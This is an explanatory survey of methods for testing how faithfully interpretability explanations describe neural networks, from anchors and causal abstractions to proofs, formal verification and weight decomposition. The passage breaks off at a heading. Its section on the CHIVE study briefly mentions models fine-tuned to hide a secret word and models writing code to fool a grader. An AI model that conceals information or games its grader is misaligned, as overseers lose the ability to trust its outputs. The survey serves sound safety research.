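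$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ applies to } z\big] \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[A \text{ applies to } z\big]$$

The search looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that very probably have a precision of at least 95%. Precision alone would be a poor target, because a rule that applies only to $x$ is always right. Preferring high coverage eliminates that rule whenever a broader one also meets the precision requirement.

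Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on held-out data about incomes, reoffending and loans, with three models for each dataset. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, but a single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases. A well-chosen set of anchors covered many more. For one of the reoffending models, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, and ten anchors chosen this way together covered about half.

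They also asked 26 students to predict a model's answers on new cases, with the option of saying "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor answered 43.1% of the questions and got all of them right. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, which fits a linear function around an input, answered 89.2% and got 68.3% of those right. LIME led to more correct answers overall, 60.9% of all questions against 43.1%, but which method is better depends on how much worse a mistake is than no answer. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, LIME's score falls to 32.6%, while the score for anchors stays at 43.1%.

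The coverage in the formula is easy to inflate because it is measured on altered copies of one input. For text, the copies keep the original's length and grammar but swap in similar words, so a rule could apply to many of them and to hardly any real reviews. Coverage figures from held-out data are more trustworthy because they are measured on real inputs. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity tries to avoid the same problem by using explanations to predict the network's output only on real inputs.

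Low coverage can also result from the model's behavior rather than a flaw in the explainer. In one income example, the model gave its answer a probability of 0.57, so almost any change to the input would have reversed it. The anchor needed nine conditions on a person described by twelve attributes, probably because there was no short, broad rule to find.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measured coverage and fidelity separately for algorithms inside a network and plotted one against the other. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They then used interchange interventions to find out what each layer had computed. For example, a layer might store $X + Y$ with $Z$ still to be added, or $Z$ by itself.

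One candidate algorithm is trivial. Its only internal variable is the complete sum, so swapping the variable is the same as swapping the answer. It was perfectly accurate at every layer but reveals nothing about how the network adds. In the middle layers, no other algorithm was completely accurate. Pîslar and colleagues therefore allowed different algorithms to explain different inputs, and left the remaining inputs to the trivial one. They call the result's coverage its strength:

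$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

The trivial algorithm never fails, so using it is like falling back on the original network. If the two measures were combined into a single score, a researcher could score well by assigning every input to the trivial algorithm, so they have to stay separate.

To assign the inputs, Pîslar and colleagues:

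1. Take every pair of inputs and record, for each algorithm, how many of the two possible swaps between them give the predicted output.
2. Build a set of inputs for each algorithm, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, and stop when the set's average accuracy would fall below a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest set to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with what is left.

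The thresholds were 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. On the addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms at the high thresholds, but the advantage disappeared at 80%. A second task, evaluating short logical expressions, had only 64 possible inputs. At the 100% threshold, the single algorithms covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80%, every algorithm covered all 64. A claim of full coverage therefore means little without the accuracy threshold used.

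A false claim can meet the 100% threshold because only swaps between inputs in the same set count. Suppose someone claims that certain directions in the activations store $X$, but changing those directions has no effect on the output. If $X$ is 3 for every input in the set, the swaps never change $X$, so they can't test the claim and it scores 100%. The same problem occurs in causal scrubbing with a constant input.

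On the addition task, 100 of the 1,000 inputs have $X = 3$, so idle directions can reach a strength of 10%. On the logic task, each variable has two values, so they can reach 50%. A second set of idle directions can cover half of the remaining inputs, for a total of 75%. Pîslar and colleagues trained their directions to carry the variables, so their results may well be sound. But of the three figures for the logic task, only the 88% is higher than idle directions could reach. A null comparison with random directions would help show how much of the rest is real.

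### Assuming the worst about uncovered inputs

Another option is to assume that an explanation is as uninformative as possible wherever it doesn't apply. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026) do this in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. An explanation of a class is a set of small graphs, called motifs, that are supposed to contain the patterns the network recognises. Researchers usually judge a motif by its class score, the network's confidence that the motif belongs to the class, but a motif can score highly without resembling anything in the data.

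Let $\phi(G)$ be the network's activation for a graph $G$, and let $m_k$ be its activation for the $k$-th motif. The distance from $G$ to the nearest motif is $D(G) = \min_k \lVert \phi(G) - m_k \rVert$, and coverage is the share of the class within a radius $r$ of some motif:

$$\text{Cov}(r) = \Pr\big[D(G) \leq r \mid \text{the network assigns } G \text{ to the class}\big]$$

Saha and Bandyopadhyay connect this to what they call sufficiency risk. They group graphs by their nearest motif, put the uncovered graphs in a group of their own, and ask how much class scores still vary within the groups. If $L$ is the most that the class score can change per unit of distance, then

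$$\text{risk} \leq L^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[D(G)^2\, \mathbf{1}\{D(G) \leq r\}\big] + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 - \text{Cov}(r)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the penalty for covered graphs, which grows with their distance from a motif. The other term adds a penalty of ¼ for each uncovered graph, because ¼ is the largest possible variance of a number between 0 and 1. The bound is tightest at $r = 1/(2L)$, where a graph at the edge of the covered region adds the same penalty whether it is covered or left out.

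Coverage exposed differences that class scores had hidden:

| Class | Method | Class score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules that cause mutations | GNNInterpreter | 0.987 | 0.411 |
| Molecules that cause mutations | PAGE | 0.992 | 0.778 |
| Molecules that don't inhibit HIV | GNNInterpreter | 0.929 | 0.431 |
| Molecules that don't inhibit HIV | PAGE | 0.937 | 0.311 |

For the mutation-causing molecules, GNNInterpreter produced disconnected, chemically impossible graphs. The 95% margin of error on each coverage figure for that class is 0.117, so sampling noise doesn't explain the gap between them. Saha and Bandyopadhyay also built a dataset in which each class contained two different shapes. Motifs showing only one shape had similar class scores to motifs showing both, but much lower coverage.

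A low-coverage motif can still reveal something true about the network. In another artificial dataset, random graphs with none of the four target shapes scored higher for one class than that class's own shape did. The network had apparently learned to choose this class whenever it detected no convincing sign of the other three. The random graphs exposed this rule even though they looked nothing like the class's usual members and so had low coverage.

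The coverage figure also guarantees less than the word "certified" suggests. At the best radius, the bound lies between ¼(1 − coverage) and ¼, depending on how close the covered graphs are to their motifs. If they are all near the limit of that radius, even 100% coverage gives a bound of ¼, which holds for any explanation. The risk itself can also be low for an empty explanation. If every graph in the class has a score between 0.9 and 1, the variance is at most 0.0025 regardless of the motif.

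An explainer could raise its coverage by returning typical members of the class, without identifying which part of them the network relies on. Returning every member would give full coverage but amount to a lookup table. Saha and Bandyopadhyay discourage both strategies with two further measures, one for how quickly coverage accumulates as motifs are added and one for how much the motifs overlap. On a dataset of film collaborations, PAGE's ten motifs covered at least 94.7% of each class but had the maximum overlap, so any one of them would have covered as much as all ten.

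### Paying for an explanation in bits

Description length measures coverage, accuracy and complexity in the same unit. Recording an event that had probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so better predictions make for a shorter record. Suppose we want to record a network's outputs on $N$ tokens. We could use the same default predictions throughout, or we could spend $K$ bits writing down an explanation and use its predictions wherever it applies. If the explanation saves $g$ bits on each token it covers, then

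$$\text{net saving} = N c\, g - K$$

If an explanation covers 1,000 of a million tokens and saves 2 bits on each, it saves 2,000 bits in total. If it takes 5,000 bits to write down, the record ends up 3,000 bits longer, however accurate the explanation is on those 1,000 tokens. It would have to cover 2,500 tokens, or 0.25% of the text, to save as many bits as it adds. At 3% coverage, it would save 60,000 bits, far more than the 5,000 it adds.

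This also removes the easy fallback of using the original network on uncovered tokens. The explanation's length would then have to include the network, and GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Memorising tokens doesn't help either. Just specifying which 1,000 tokens out of a million to memorise takes about 11,400 bits, far more than the 2,000 it could save. Similarly, specifying a set of half the 1,000 inputs in the addition experiment would add about 995 bits, unless a short rule picks out the set.

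Description length on its own is indifferent to mechanism. If a circuit of logic gates always outputs TRUE, the shortest description of its behaviour is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, addresses this in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* by treating the behaviour as a coincidence that needs explaining:

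$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}$$

The explanation's own surprise is the number of things that had to "work out" for no apparent reason, such as a gate being one type rather than another. ARC's example is a circuit with eight binary inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. A final OR gate joins its top and bottom halves, which take the same inputs. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input pairs, so knowing about the final gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. The last column below repeats the calculation for a test set of only 16 inputs.

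| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Total on 256 inputs | Total on 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 16 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 107.25 | 7.6 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 107.17 | 21.7 |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete, because either a statement or its negation must be true. On all 256 inputs, it takes by far the fewest bits. On 16 inputs, it takes more bits than no explanation, and the shallow remark about the OR gate takes the fewest. The complete explanation takes the fewest only with 54 or more inputs. Counting bits therefore doesn't make up for a small test set, because inputs that aren't in the record add no bits.

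A researcher can also skew the calculation in the other direction by choosing a large $N$. If the text is long enough, an explanation that saves bits on a fixed share of tokens will save more bits than it takes to describe, so a positive saving means little unless the researcher fixed $N$ in advance. The break-even coverage for a stated $N$ is more informative.

The length of an explanation also depends on the language we write it in. Naming 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes about 95 bits. But those heads contain about 5.1 million weights, and writing them down at 16 bits each takes roughly 82 million bits. If the circuit saves 2 bits per token, it would have to cover 41 million tokens before the savings matched that length. A researcher who only wants to point to part of the network can reasonably use the 95-bit figure, but one who claims to have replaced the network with something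 simpler has to count the weights.

ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation when nothing else has a lower total surprise, which seems right for a network that has only memorised facts. ARC hopes to find low-surprise explanations of real networks by gradient descent, but its worked example has just 15 AND and OR gates, and ARC leaves many details for later.

### Predictions about real conversations

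*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a direct test of whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour in ordinary use, which none of the measures above provides. Its system, CHIVE, starts with tens of thousands of prompts, about 91% of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model reads them and picks out unexpected behaviour. The same model then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling new responses after each one, to find what causes the behaviour.

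In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names apparently caused the error.

Each investigation provides up to four claims of the form "this edit would change this behaviour". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. It does this with and without a tool for reading the target model's activations, and the difference in its performance is the tool's uplift:

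$$\text{uplift} = \text{score with the tool} - \text{score from the conversation alone}$$

This measure applies the earlier subtraction, with a capable reader as the fallback. A tool earns no points on questions where it gives the reader no useful information, and it loses points where it misleads the reader.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools. Sparse autoencoders list the features active at chosen tokens, natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in words, and activation oracles answer questions about activations. None of them improved the predictions on either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. This held whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and also when another model optimised overnight how the predictor used the tools.

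The tools did improve some answers. For the misnamed parameters, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the cause. In other cases the outputs missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but both were already visible in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

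The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and asked an investigator to find it. The investigator could look for concepts that were active in the model but absent from the conversation. Ordinary behaviour is usually a response to something in the prompt, so this search finds nothing that stands out. The earlier successes came from a narrow set of artificially trained models and didn't carry over to these conversations.

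CHIVE's sample isn't representative of real use, though. It selects surprising behaviour, leaves out edits with intermediate effects, and filters out cases without a clear cause, although removing the filters didn't change the conclusions. Most of the behaviours are also fairly simple, whereas Anthropic uses tools like these before releasing its models, often to investigate more sophisticated behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may work better on such cases, but for now they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence".

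A tool's descriptions can also be accurate and still give zero uplift, if the predictor could already work them out. Conversely, a method could do well on CHIVE without any insight into the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training seems to have taught them how the target typically behaves, which an outside observer can learn just as well.

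### What benchmarks leave out

Standard benchmarks for circuits still charge for size but not for missing inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on four tasks, including the name task and arithmetic. For each method, they find circuits $C_k$ that keep a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, from 0.1% up to 100%, and measure each circuit's fidelity $f$ on the task. One of their two summary scores is the circuit-model distance:

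$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk$$

A method gets a low (good) distance if even its small circuits match the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the best method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75, so the result is informative as a comparison with random circuits. But the distance is an integral over circuit sizes and does not account for how many inputs the explanation covers.

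In the part of the benchmark that looks for an algorithm's variables inside a model, Mueller and colleagues also discard every example that the model gets wrong. Gemma-2 2B answered 65% of the addition problems correctly, so this removes at least a third of them, and an explanation's score doesn't fall when it fails to predict those mistakes. Mueller and colleagues suggest covering failures in a later version.

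They acknowledge that repeatedly studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions". They added two tasks that circuit researchers had rarely or never studied, one of which uses real school science questions. Their private test set for the name task also contains new names and objects. Measuring coverage would be harder, because someone would have to decide which passages of ordinary text count as examples of each task.

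The table compares the measures, all of which average over inputs. A rare but serious error therefore has little effect on an explanation's score, which is one argument for worst-case scores.

| Measure | Charge for uncovered inputs | How a poor explanation could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and coverage of rules | Lower coverage, which counts only after precision passes its threshold | Measure coverage on altered copies of one input |
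| Strength and interchange-intervention accuracy | Lower strength | Choose sets of inputs on which the variable never changes |
| Certified coverage | The largest possible variance, ¼ for each input | Return typical members of the class |
| Description length and surprise accounting | The full cost of recording them without the explanation's help | Leave inputs out of the record, or choose a language that makes the explanation short |
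| Uplift on real conversations | No gain, and a loss if the tool misleads | Learn the model's habits without reading its internals |
| Circuit-model distance | None | Use prompts that all have the same format |

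## Can an explanation be tested beyond a sample of inputs?

One way to find an explanation's worst failures is to rank inputs by how much the explanation and the network disagree, then examine the top-ranked ones.

### Ranking prompts by disagreement

This is how uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits: the name circuit, a circuit for the later-year task, and one that completes Python documentation in a small model without MLPs. For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and another 1,000 to supply replacement activations, and tried all million pairs. They measured disagreement with the KL divergence, which compares the model's probability $p(t)$ for each possible next token $t$ with the circuit's probability $q(t)$:

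$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's is zero when both assign the same probabilities. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Completing documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
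| Naming a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The name circuit's worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace, though these are ordinary prompts from the task. To explain this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are usually idle but respond to romantic objects. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so others may cause similar failures.

In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement prompt, which included a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the prompt it was completing. The later-year circuit's top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst pairs.

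The name circuit's average is also high, even though the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. This test is much stricter because it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of two names, and because the replacement prompts could differ in place and object as well as names. A circuit that correctly explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" could therefore still do badly.

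A ranking like this can give a statistical guarantee about the tail. With 59 independent samples, the largest disagreement is at least as large as the true 95th percentile with 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. A tight bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, requires about 31,000 samples. No number of samples can bound the maximum this way. The million pairs reuse the same prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count them as 1,000 samples.

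The method needs only ordinary runs of the model, so it works on large models. But its results apply only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from, which here was a few templates.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over its whole input distribution.

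In one experiment, researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The proposed explanation of how these models work is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

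A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights whose result never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The result is therefore a lower bound on accuracy, which a wrong explanation can make weak but not false. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

We can find the network's exact accuracy without understanding how it works by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations. Without any computation, we can conclude only that the accuracy is at least 0%. This bound is vacuous because it holds for every network. An explanation is useful if it gives a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

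| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Approximate one path, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

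The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. This is similar to the effective parameter count. Running every input leaves 1.1 billion free parameters because it treats the network as a lookup table, with 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The second proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because a one-layer network of this kind that is right on all of those must be right on the rest. For example, if the network is right on (50, 10, 10, 30), (50, 20, 20, 30) and others built the same way, it must also be right on (50, 10, 20, 30).

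Shorter proofs need approximations. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify what a part of the network does, the proof assumes the worst possible value for that part. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Mean and resample ablation use typical values instead, so they can miss a harmful combination of values.

We can use understanding to improve a bound by regrouping terms. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of $f + g$, where $f = -10y$, $g = 10y + z$, $y$ is 0 or 1, and $z$ is −1 or 1. The answer is −1, because the two terms in $y$ cancel. If we minimize each function separately, we get a bound of −10 − 1 = −11, because $f$ is smallest when $y = 1$ and $g$ is smallest when $y = 0$. But if we know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, we can move $10y$ into $f$ first, and the bound becomes −1. In the table, this step raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

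Some proofs assume that the head's attention depends on a single direction, which represents the size of the number. Among networks tested with the same kind of proof, those that fit this description more closely tended to get better bounds. This is good evidence that the method can be used to distinguish a more faithful explanation from a less faithful one.

The guarantee covers every input these networks can receive, but the networks are tiny. Gross and colleagues could run the exhaustive check only for inputs of up to four numbers. They also had trouble with small errors that add up. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 1. When they approximated three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became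 trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about the typical case could avoid this problem, but would give up the certainty of a proof.

### Guarantees around a few images

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something about the circuit itself. They require it to agree with the network on every input in a continuous region, not just at sampled points. For image classifiers, let $M(z)$ be the network's logit for the correct class of image $z$, and $\hat{M}(z)$ the circuit's. A circuit is input-robust if

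$$\lvert \hat{M}(z) - M(z) \rvert \leq \delta \quad \text{whenever } \lvert z_i - x_i \rvert \leq \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

for each reference image $x$. The region contains every image that we can make by changing each pixel of a reference image by up to $\epsilon$.

To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. The search starts with the whole network and tests one component at a time, removing it only if the verifier proves that the condition still holds.

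They compared this with the same search when it checks only the reference images, three at a time.

| Images | Components in network | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold across the region | Size of certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
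| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all hold across the region by construction and are only slightly larger. But three images is a very small test set, so the low percentages don't show how circuits tested on hundreds of inputs would do. The percentages also depend on the criterion. When a circuit only had to keep half the network's lead for its top class over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary digit circuits held.

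The regions are tiny. For images of everyday objects, $\epsilon$ was 0.015, and the altered images look almost identical to the originals. Each region contains infinitely many images, but a new photograph would almost never fall inside one, so the guarantee covers almost none of the operating distribution.

Widening the region makes the explanation less useful. For digits, certified circuits averaged 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and 28.8 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, so the circuits for the wider region simplify the network very little.

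Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the replacement activations. They keep the image fixed and let the ablated components take any values that the network would produce on a nearby image. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the certified digit circuits had only 11.3 neurons, compared with 19.9 for circuits found with zero ablation. They are smaller partly because the test is easier. If the region of nearby images shrank to the image itself, every replacement would equal the original activation and even an empty circuit would pass, so a proof over a narrow enough region can be as vacuous as a score on a narrow test set.

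Requiring both guarantees together can prevent one kind of unnecessary component. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x$. Removing either ReLU changes the output, but removing both doesn't. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three terms. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if the region for replacements includes the region for inputs, and if any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. The second condition is strong. Even when both conditions hold, a smaller circuit made of different components may exist.

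The computation required will limit this method for some time. Exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. On images of everyday objects, certifying against changes in replacement activations took about 90 minutes per circuit, and 31% of the checks on the ordinary circuits timed out.

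### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to explain the network's weights across its whole training distribution, without choosing a task first. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied this approach in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The work comes mainly from Goodfire and extends the earlier method of splitting weights into components that add up to the original weights.

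They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction $v_c$ from the activation and writes a single direction $u_c$. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from $g_c = 0$ to $g_c = 1$. The weights can then vary:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top \qquad \text{with } g_c \leq m_c \leq 1$$

A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ must stay on, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be on, off or anywhere in between. An extra term covers any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original matrix, and the method treats this term as unimportant. The model's predictions should hardly change under any permitted setting. Training uses random settings and settings optimised by gradient search to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. It also penalises marking many subcomponents as important.

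Pruning can create a false circuit by leaving some effects uncancelled, and varying the unimportant subcomponents makes this harder. It also discourages lookup tables, in which a decomposition has a separate component for every training text and uses only that component to reproduce the output. The variation may turn on components made for other texts, which would spoil the prediction. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate parts of a network using sparse features, used nearly all the features they were given.

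### What damaging ablations reveal

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a circuit behind this prediction both with and without the search for damaging ablations.

| How they found the circuit | Subcomponents | Probability of "her" with everything else off | Probability under damaging ablations |
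|---|---|---|---|
| Without damaging ablations | 6 | 89.5% | less than 0.05% |
| With damaging ablations | 150 | 100% | 44.3% |

The small circuit also predicts "her" on "The lady lost her crown", so testing it on a similar prompt wouldn't have exposed the problem. Its six parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways in the larger circuit, which suggests it is incomplete rather than false. The small circuit promotes "her" but leaves out the parts that keep other pathways from promoting different words. Even the larger circuit misses something, since its 44.3% is below the model's 58.6%.

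A second example shows that an ordinary test can miss a necessary part. The model predicts ">" at the end of "<u,v" with a probability of 54.7%. If the subcomponents that write the second layer's attention output are removed from the model, this drops to 1.5%. If they are removed from the circuit while everything outside the circuit is off, the probability stays at nearly 100%, so they appear unnecessary. Under damaging ablations, the probability falls to 2.1%.

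The full decomposition uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token. With all 10,000 on, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important ones on, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original model reached after 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore leaves out much of what the model has learned.

Its measured robustness also depends on how long the search runs. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging settings, 3.84 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives about 67. The method is therefore a demanding test, but it can't prove robustness.

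Requiring complete robustness may be too strict, since an adversary can exploit noise to break even a good explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues don't settle how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which inputs.

They also tested whether they understood one subcomponent well enough to edit it. It was active on the first character of emoticons, so they changed the direction it writes to make the model complete emoticons with "o". The edit worked, though they chose the task because it looked easy. For comparison, they fine-tuned small additions to the same weight matrix. With ten training examples, fine-tuning caused less disruption than the manual edit in text close to emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it caused less disruption in both.

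The decomposition covers a much wider domain than the other methods here because its inputs come from the model's training text. But the search is for damaging ablations, not damaging inputs, and the loss averages over text, so failures on rare inputs could go unnoticed. The model is also only about half the size of GPT-2 small, and the decomposition leaves out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations, which hold more than half of the model's parameters.

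## When is a narrow explanation enough, and what do wide tests miss?

Explaining a network on all its inputs is much harder than explaining it on a few, so researchers disagree about how wide a range of inputs an explanation needs to cover. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, debated this with researchers from Redwood Research in 2023. The debate began with a post by Buck Shlegeris about skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if X appeared earlier and the current token is Y, make Z more likely next".

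Olah and others at Anthropic had described transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs as collections of such rules, which people could read directly from the weights. Shlegeris objected that the rules compete, because a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. He imagined a head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles but, in a Python file, attends to Python keywords and writes nothing. Anyone who read only the noun rules would wrongly expect them to operate in code. He concluded that researchers should accept that explanations depend on the data distribution instead of trying to avoid that dependence.

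### Binding strengths and blocking lists

Olah agreed that the rules compete, and compared them to proteins that can block one another from binding. A global account lists how strongly each protein binds, while an on-distribution account lists which proteins block which in practice. Suppose proteins A, B and C bind with strengths 100, 10 and 1, and every cell contains either A and C or B and C. The on-distribution account, "A blocks C, and B blocks C", is right about every cell. But it can't predict what would happen in a cell containing both A and B, whereas the list of strengths predicts that A would block B. Anyone who knows the binding strengths and which proteins occur together can also work out the on-distribution account.

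Olah accepted the use of data, which he compared to watching a program run while reverse engineering it, and he thought a distribution could help separate useful behaviour from quirks. For example, a head that promotes "mind" and "bay" whenever "keep" appeared earlier helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also promotes "keep in bay". The weights promote all three phrases in the same way, so we need to know what English text looks like before we can call the last one a bug.

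His main concern was safety. He wanted to know how models would behave on unfamiliar inputs, where a narrow explanation is most likely to fail. A narrow explanation had also misled him before. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and quickly found patterns that suggested an explanation. It failed on the full training distribution, where the components he thought he understood were doing other things, often most of the time. He worried far more about misleading explanations like this one than about merely incomplete ones. He described the investigation as casual and much less rigorous than causal scrubbing, so it is weak evidence against careful narrow work.

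One reply pointed out that the usual account of induction heads also describes what they do on particular inputs. Olah answered that most of these heads seem to be primarily induction heads, based on an informal look at many random pieces of text. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Nanda, Greenblatt and Shlegeris, 2023) discusses a stricter test, which replaces the heads with code that only continues repeated sequences, and estimates that this would recover about 10% to 20% of the loss. Both views could be right, because a loose description can fit most of what a head does while a precise version misses most of the head's effect.

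### Training a small model instead

A Redwood researcher suggested that, by default, people should instead train a small model on a narrow distribution and interpret that model. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought the name task was not typical of GPT-2's training text, and doubted that studying the task in GPT-2 was much more interesting than studying it in a model trained on that task.

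Olah said he might prefer the small model. Large models seem to use superposition, packing many features and circuits into the same components. A narrow set of inputs may activate only one of the overlapping circuits, and the others appear when the inputs widen. A small model's operating distribution is the narrow task, so researchers can test an explanation on everything the model was trained to do. They then have to ask what the small model reveals about the large one.

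For the name task, the answer seems to be not much. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version with six names and 60 possible sequences. One attention layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. The first head mainly promotes both names, while the second mainly promotes the right name and suppresses the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ stand for the directions that promote the right and wrong names, the total is roughly

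$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

so the wrong name cancels out. GPT-2 instead uses heads in several layers that pass information from one to the next.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. It was about as accurate, but its second head used the first head's output to compute where to attend. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from that computation, accuracy fell by nearly 100%. Even models trained on the same 60 sequences can therefore learn different mechanisms. Studying these models shows how a transformer could do the task, but finding out how GPT-2 does it still requires studying GPT-2.

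### Explaining one bad answer

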